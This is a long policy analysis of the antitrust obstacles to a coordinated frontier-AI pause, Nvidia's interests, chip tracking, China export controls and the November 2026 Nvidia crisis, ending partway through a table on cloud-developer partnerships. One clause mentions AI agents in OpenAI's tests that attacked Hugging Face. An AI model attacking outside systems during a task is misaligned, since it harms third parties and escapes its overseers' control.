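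Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen. On 15 September he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If Meta stayed out of an agreement, other developers would have less reason to stick to it.

Two months earlier, in July, senior employees of several leading developers had signed an open letter that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

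### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court has long held that it forbids only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. These include price-fixing, bid-rigging, and agreements between competitors to restrict output. If the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread, the price goes up much as it would if they had agreed on a price.

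Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, for instance by letting them create a product that none could have built alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

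A pause looks more like the bakeries' agreement than like a joint product. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Customers would lose the better models that competition might have brought them sooner. Developers could argue that output would not fall because they would keep selling their existing models to anyone who wanted them, but Holland & Knight's definition of an output restriction includes limits on quality and pace.

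An agreement that is illegal per se remains illegal even if the parties have good motives. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients at public expense and refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would give the poor a better defence, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se.

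### Why a safety defence may fail

A court might decide that an AI pause is unusual enough to be judged under the rule of reason. The developers would then argue that the pause made AI safer, and their opponents would cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had an ethics rule that barred members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to careless work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

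Amodei's argument is uncomfortably close to the engineers'. He thinks commercial competition increases the risks of AI, and he wants companies to agree to limit that competition. Developers might do better to argue that customers want safe products and that the agreement helps supply them, since this is a benefit within the market. But a plaintiff could reply that any developer is free to make a safer model on its own and charge more for it.

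Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety, and that if they did it once, others would ask them to do the same for many other social goals. I find the objection persuasive as a reading of the law. It also means that courts may be least able to consider the best argument for a pause, which is the danger to everyone else.

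Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might prefer to avoid one. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. Suppose a jury found that a six-month pause had made a subscription worth $5 a month less to each of 20 million subscribers. Their loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion, and they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies that agreed to pause. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government doesn't object to the agreement.

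### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the first such case on 18 September, in a federal court in Northern California. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, and want to represent the companies' other paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI, mostly on the day Amodei published his essay, and they trace the agreement back to the employees' letter. They object to a "shortcut" in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

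The antitrust case looks weak on the public evidence. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Several executives praised an essay on the same day, but that is very different from agreeing to limit a product, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may likewise need evidence that the companies kept a better model from them. A written agreement to pause, with dates and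 limits, would make both points much easier to prove.

### How a coordinated pause would work

Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to be the most developed proposal for a pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
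4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends mainly on what makes the other developers stop. Felstead compares three versions:

| Version | What makes the other developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
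| Auditor-run | Each has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Contractual | They have promised one another to pause | High, because a court may hold the agreement illegal per se |

In the auditor-run version, no developer has a contract with a competitor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's product, so Felstead thinks the separate contracts would together work like a joint restraint.

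American courts have disagreed about a comparable arrangement in hotel pricing, according to Legal 500. Customers alleged that Atlantic City casino-hotels gave private price and occupancy data to a shared software service, which recommended room rates. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived their price-fixing claim, partly because of that pooled data. In 2025 the appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas, though on somewhat different allegations. An AI auditor would probably need to see each developer's private test results, which would make it more like the Atlantic City software.

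The features that would make a pause effective are also the evidence an antitrust plaintiff would look for. A written commitment proves that an agreement exists. If developers must notify one another of a failed test, they are exchanging private information about future products. Inspections look like companies checking that the others kept their side of a bargain, and penalties for racing look like a cartel's punishment of a member that sells too much. The two arrangements resemble each other because cartel members are tempted to cheat in much the same way as AI developers, and a cartel that cannot detect and punish cheating tends to collapse.

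A pause needs more of these features if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where only penalties will make them slow down, than if they are in a stag hunt, where trustworthy information is enough. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information without any agreement between competitors. Each company would publish its evaluators' findings, and its rivals would decide separately what to do.

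I think the best chance of a joint slowdown under existing law is for one company to announce that it will stop if its rival does. But if the rival then stops, a court may decide that the two have made an agreement.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay, Amodei recognised the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers or at least made them possible, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

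Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described a larger request, reporting on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss a pause, but it would not by itself protect an agreement to limit training. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

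Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, using business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they also offer a way to structure safety talks. In October 2025, the investor David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related charge, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups.

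The Justice Department was more welcoming but did not offer a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, said that anyone from a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC reassured companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as distinct from information about prices, output or business plans.

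Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing law covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

Kanter's argument is strong for some kinds of cooperation. As the Mondaq analysis explains, warning other developers about a flaw in a model or reporting an incident is close to what the 2014 statement allows. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation are much closer to the decisions on which competitors are supposed to compete. Even if legitimate collaboration needs no exemption, a joint slowdown may not be legitimate. Khan's argument also has a gap, because the agents that attacked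 Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests and were not a product on sale.

Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge something the company plans to do. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987. Even while a letter is in effect, subscribers or a state attorney general can still sue. Woodward also may not be there to issue one, because in July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division.

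Informal government approval offers even less legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices partly by arguing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this would give them no immunity.

That ruling bears on the White House accord of September 2026. The companies that signed it agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Meetings about audits should raise few problems. But if the companies used the meetings to agree on how fast to train new models, Trump's support would not protect them.

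Congress has already passed some partial exemptions. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The act suits a joint safety laboratory much better than a promise to do less research. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government has used it to increase the supply of goods such as medical equipment, so using it for a slowdown would be hard to justify.

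Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for research, testing and warnings, but a binding limit on development is much harder to fit within those avenues.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies

Ferguson's suspicion has some precedent. One of the Chamber's experts warned of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". In 1980, for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield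 them from antitrust liability.

AI developers could also profit from a slowdown because they spend heavily on training to keep up with one another. Suppose two developers each have $10 billion in revenue and spend $6 billion on training. If both halve their training spending and keep all their customers, each one's profit rises from $4 billion to $7 billion (ignoring other costs).

An agreement among the leading developers to slow down works only if their customers cannot switch to open models, which could catch up during a pause of several months. The leaders would have to bring the makers of those models into the agreement or persuade a government to restrict them. Ferguson's worry about regulation combined with an exemption makes the most sense in this situation.

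Different kinds of slowdown would also help different companies. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the most capable model is likely to fail a test first. Its developer then has to stop, while a developer with a weaker model can keep going until its model is similar enough that it must stop too, so the gap between them narrows. A cap on training or a costly safety standard would protect the leaders for the reasons given earlier, particularly if they wrote the rules.

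AI shares fell in September after the chief executives backed a slower pace, which is weak evidence that the leading developers would lose from a slowdown. If investors had expected a profitable cartel, the shares should have risen. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time, and a slowdown could hurt chip suppliers while helping developers.

Critics charge that leading AI companies would use a slowdown to keep out competitors. On balance, that is a good reason not to let those companies set the terms in private, but a much weaker argument against slowing down under rules that someone else writes.

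### A legal duty to stop

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind developers that refused to join a private agreement. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed any exemption, also preferred to regulate AI before harm occurs.

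Developers could lawfully campaign together for a law that limits them all. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had jointly promoted laws that would harm competing truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from acting together to influence legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore take a much smaller legal risk if they jointly ask Congress to limit them than if they agree on the same limits between themselves.

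If Congress passed a statute but left developers to negotiate the thresholds, they would still need legal protection for those negotiations. Costly requirements in the statute could also make it harder for new companies to compete with established developers.

Felstead wrote in June that no such law seemed imminent, and the bills that followed were more modest. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two from July. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is meant to ensure that developers can shut down the most powerful systems, but a working off switch would not stop a developer from training its next model as fast as it liked.

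A rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may have been the closest thing in Congress in autumn 2026 to a law controlling the pace of AI development. Representative Lori Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Disclosure would make it easier for developers to trust one another, but would not require any of them to stop. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the congressional proposals for mandatory audits, testing and shutdown mechanisms have yet to become law.

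Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but calls its scope and timing uncertain because Trump is still president. By late November, lawmakers were pushing to use the defence bill to restrict chip sales to China. In October, Ferguson also became a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

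## Why chip suppliers resist limits on sales but favour more buyers

A law ordering developers to stop would need a way to catch those that carried on, and the most practical way is to track their chips. That gives chip suppliers a part in any enforced slowdown, and their interests differ from those of developers. Nvidia loses money if governments limit how many chips it can sell, but gains if more companies and countries buy them, because it sells more and depends less on its largest customers. It therefore has reason to oppose most kinds of slowdown and welcome some kinds of dispersal.

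### What a cap on chips would cost

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, every $100 of lost sales costs Nvidia about $75 in gross profit.

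A cap would also make chips scarce and raise their price, which would offset part of the supplier's loss. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, and a dominant supplier earns the most by selling 2 million a year at $30,000 each. Its profit is 2 million × $20,000, or $40 billion. If a government then caps sales at 1 million and buyers bid the price up to $40,000, profit falls to 1 million × $30,000, or $30 billion, a drop of only a quarter even though sales halved. The cap still can't increase the supplier's profit, because the supplier was always free to sell 1 million chips at $40,000 and chose not to.

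Suppliers that compete closely with one another could gain from a cap on sales, because lower output across the industry could raise prices enough to increase their profits. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory may be closer to this position. Nvidia, which has most of the accelerator market, is closer to a dominant supplier, which has less to gain from a cap because it can already keep prices high by limiting its own sales.

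The example also leaves out Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, three times the revenue it expects in the following quarter. A sudden cap on sales would leave it with contracts for components it could not use.

Other forms of slowdown threaten Nvidia less. Requiring developers to test models before release need not reduce chip sales and might increase them, since tests also take compute. If the size of training runs were limited, developers could still use the same chips to serve customers. A long pause would threaten Nvidia more than either of these measures, because developers order chips expecting revenue from new models to cover the cost.

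### Why Nvidia wants more customers

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to replace it. Google designs most of the AI chips it uses, and Amazon and Microsoft have chips of their own. A buyer that accounts for a large part of a supplier's sales and has an alternative can insist on better terms. A hospital group or a small country that wants its own data centre has far less bargaining power and will not design its own chips.

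Nvidia's customer base is already widening. The largest cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls "hyperscale" customers, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter. Other customers, including smaller cloud providers and industrial companies, bought $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier. The growth rates imply that their share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%.

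Control has spread less than the number of chip buyers suggests. Some of the other buyers are neoclouds, smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI chips, and they may rent their chips to the same few frontier developers that use Amazon or Microsoft. Whoever rents the chips, each neocloud improves Nvidia's bargaining position by giving it another company to sell to.

Nvidia's investments in developers fit the same interest. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Two months later it announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which had relied heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. If a developer spends $10 billion of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's products, Nvidia earns about $7.5 billion in gross profit at its current margin and keeps its shares in the developer. The investment gains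 Nvidia much less if the developer would have bought the chips anyway.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic are already among the leading developers, so funding them does little to disperse control. Nvidia wants more chips in use and no customer strong enough to dictate terms. It can get both from a market with a few very large developers, as long as they buy computing from several cloud providers and keep competing.

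Open-weight models suit Nvidia even better. Models and the processors that run them are complements, meaning goods that people use together, so when models become cheaper, demand for processors tends to rise. A company that can download a capable model for free has more money left to buy or rent chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive defended open models as important to America's "freedom to innovate" and useful for research on safety. These claims may be right, but they also favour his company.

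Free models could also reduce Nvidia's sales. They take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need it to pay for the compute they have ordered. Open models can also run on other companies' chips, including those of China's Huawei. Nvidia gains only if the new demand exceeds the orders it loses and most of the new users choose its products.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, would help with the second condition. The price of $12.93 billion, reported in The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026), is about ten days of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could keep the site open to everyone and still steer users towards its own chips, for example by preparing new models for them before preparing versions for rival chips. The purchase could therefore spread models more widely while making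 their users more dependent on Nvidia.

### Why an enforced slowdown depends on chips

Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through compute partly because chips are easy to count and come from few firms. A developer needs many thousands of them to train a frontier model. The count can be precise at the point of sale. One American export licence, for example, covers 24,780 Nvidia chips for a single company in the Didi group, the Chinese ride-hailing business (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

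Counting chips at the point of sale doesn't show what happens to them afterwards, because the buyer can resell them, ship them across a border or rent them to somebody else. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. A government that wants to enforce a limit on training therefore has to track chips after delivery, and the supplier is in the best position to help.

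### How a chip can show where it is

One well-known method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because it has to go there and back, a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, so it may be in Shanghai or near the server on a slow connection. Using several servers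 in different places can narrow the area.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear close to the server. The key needs good protection because a smuggler could try to extract it and put it in another device near the server. Disconnecting the chip from the internet also defeats the check, although a government could treat a long silence as grounds for an inspection.

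More fundamentally, location checks do not show who is using a chip. A check can correctly place a chip in Malaysia while a developer in Beijing uses it over the internet. Location checks also cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so enforcing a cap on training would require additional evidence.

Nvidia used to stress the difficulties of tracking chips. It belonged to an industry group that called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to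 IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

The reversal makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but 100,000 is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips in the China licences alone. The requirement also leaves Nvidia to police its own customers. Huang testified that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Nvidia's general counsel and then compared the company's compliance controls to those of a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

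### The dispute over sales to China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026) recounts. A year after the first restrictions, the government tightened its rules to cover chips that fell just below the old thresholds, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. For a few months from April 2025, the Trump administration also barred sales of the H20, another chip for the Chinese market.

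The Trump administration was less strict about chip exports to other countries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Companies in countries such as Singapore could therefore keep buying advanced chips without a licence, and some rented them to Chinese developers.

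Later in 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips bound for China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill with White House support, and Banks says the company spent $5 million. Huang called the proposal detrimental to the United States. He met President Trump, and the measure was then dropped from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

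Nvidia opposed the bill, but Microsoft and Amazon, two of its own customers, supported it. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, a rule about which buyers it must serve first should barely change its sales. But the bill would have given American cloud companies a legal claim to chips that Nvidia might prefer to offer elsewhere, strengthening the buyers whose bargaining power Nvidia most wants to reduce.

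In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and two behind its newest, Vera Rubin. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the decision for months. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom some months before the approval. The timing justifies an investigation but does not show that the gift bought the decision.

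The revenue share gave the government a financial interest in sales that it also had to police. The Commerce Department issued licences case by case, and by 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records on 19 November, and its release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), puts the number requested at 3.4 million. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The Pentagon has named all four as Chinese military companies.

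Lau and colleagues note that by May the suppliers had not shipped any of the chips covered by these licences. Nvidia said in November that despite receiving some licences, "we have since stopped shipping H200s to China". The wording suggests that Nvidia shipped some chips after May, but the company did not say how many.

### What the approved chips were worth

The value of the approvals depends on the price per chip, which varies with the size and terms of an order. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 879,868 chips would be worth $26.4 billion, or 23% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. The government's 25% share would be $6.6 billion. Each $10,000 change in the price changes the total by $8.8 billion. For the approvals to equal Nvidia's revenue for that quarter, each chip would have to cost about $132,000.

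Nvidia would not have received all of that money. Mathur lists approvals of roughly 225,000 AMD chips for companies in the ByteDance, Tencent and Didi groups, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. At the same price, these would bring in $19.6 billion, or $14.7 billion after the government's share. Six months of approvals would therefore bring Nvidia about 13% of one quarter's revenue. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would have been worth $102 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's total sales in the October quarter.

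Nvidia can prosper without the Chinese market for now. Eastland reports that it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October, about 2% of its revenue. Its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Nvidia's stronger argument is that if American companies cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which, over the years, it can increase production, improve its chips and set standards that other countries might adopt. Supporters of restrictions reply that controls have already slowed Chinese chipmaking and that America's lead is worth defending even if some chips still reach China. Much depends on whether a lack of customers or a lack of chipmaking equipment holds Huawei back more. If equipment is the main constraint,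 Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips will often have to do without, and the restrictions will slow Chinese developers as intended.

### The November crisis at Nvidia

The scandal that weakened Nvidia in Washington began with one of its customers, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. The company already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing rejects the espionage claims. Huang testified that he never gave the executive confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

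Huang resigned on 12 November, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. Trump argued publicly for Huang's return on 20 November and sent members of his administration to persuade the directors over the weekend, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Trump also joined a board meeting by phone, according to a Semafor report cited in Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (2026). Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

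On 23 November Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. They said they had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do."

Trump and Vance acted partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Head Topics. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that Huang said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return. Even without a bargain, the intervention makes the government's licensing decisions harder to trust, because the administration that decides which chips Nvidia may export had assured the company's board that its chief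 executive was not a security risk while Nvidia was still investigating the matter.

Trump's own officials tightened the rules despite his help. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict Chinese developers' access to chips in overseas data centres. The rule added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On the day of Huang's return, the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which blocks them from receiving American chips.

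The Commerce Department also came under scrutiny for its earlier handling of suspected smuggling by Megaspeed. Its agents spent months investigating the company until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting described by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

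### The chip bills

The crisis strengthened a group in Congress that had lost to Nvidia a year earlier. Its members now wanted to put chip limits into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than a standalone bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Opposition | Status on 4 December 2026 |
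|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips | Nvidia and the White House | Left out of the previous year's defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia and others in an industry group questioned whether tracking was feasible | Congressional leaders agreed to include it in the 2027 defence bill |
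| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad | Critics of chip limits in the defence bill, who said they would harm the industry | Congressional leaders agreed to include it in the 2027 defence bill |

Banks is also behind the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Business Times says it would treat advanced chips more like weapons and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. Accounts differ on how long the sales ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban in a revised version on 1 December, while Eastland reported three days later that it would last at least 18 months. The ban would not by itself cancel the H200 approvals, because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, but Congress might use its new powers to block future licences.

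Trump already says China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little at first. Its larger effect would be to stop a president from lifting the restriction alone. Nvidia won the H200 decision by persuading one administration, but to reverse a statute it would also need a majority in both houses of Congress.

The bills had opponents outside the company. Before Huang's return, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. At the December hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first, which was the principle of the GAIN AI Act. When Banks reminded him that he had campaigned against the act, Huang said he did not know its details.

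A third measure, the MATCH Act, would further limit the chipmaking tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply the controls to foreign companies. Toolmakers won one concession, which would let them keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, currently has more to lose there than Nvidia does.

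Shortly before Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. By 4 December neither house had voted on the final defence bill, and the White House could still lobby for changes. Even if the bills pass, they would be enforced by an export agency that both parties think has too few experts.

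These bills would slow Chinese developers, but they would not cap the total number of chips. Nvidia could sell to an American cloud company whatever it could not sell to Tencent, and developers in the United States might even get their chips sooner. Location checks would help enforce a broader slowdown, but many of the bills' supporters do not want one. "Losing this race is not an option," Scott said as he opened the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also called for limits on AI development itself, but she described the goal both parties shared as keeping American technology from the Chinese military. A cap on sales to American companies would lose Scott's support, and Nvidia's largest customers would join it in opposing the cap.

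## Why cloud companies resist separation and access rules

Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy Nvidia's chips to rent them out, so a cap on chips would limit how fast their cloud businesses could grow. They also own shares in AI developers that rent from them, and a slowdown could reduce both their rental income and the value of those shares. Their interests differ from Nvidia's when it comes to dispersing control over AI. Nvidia gains when more companies buy chips, but a cloud provider could lose customers to new competitors, or have to sell its shares in developers or serve those developers' rivals on equal terms.

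### What the cloud companies own

Three partnerships account for much of the concern about cloud companies and developers.

| Partnership | Investment and stake | Compute the developer agreed to buy | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion committed; roughly 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of Azure services on top of earlier contracts | Use of OpenAI's models and products until 2032; a share of its revenue |
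| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by late 2024; $5 billion more in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow | More than $100 billion over ten years | Sells Claude to its own cloud customers; Anthropic helps improve Amazon's chips |
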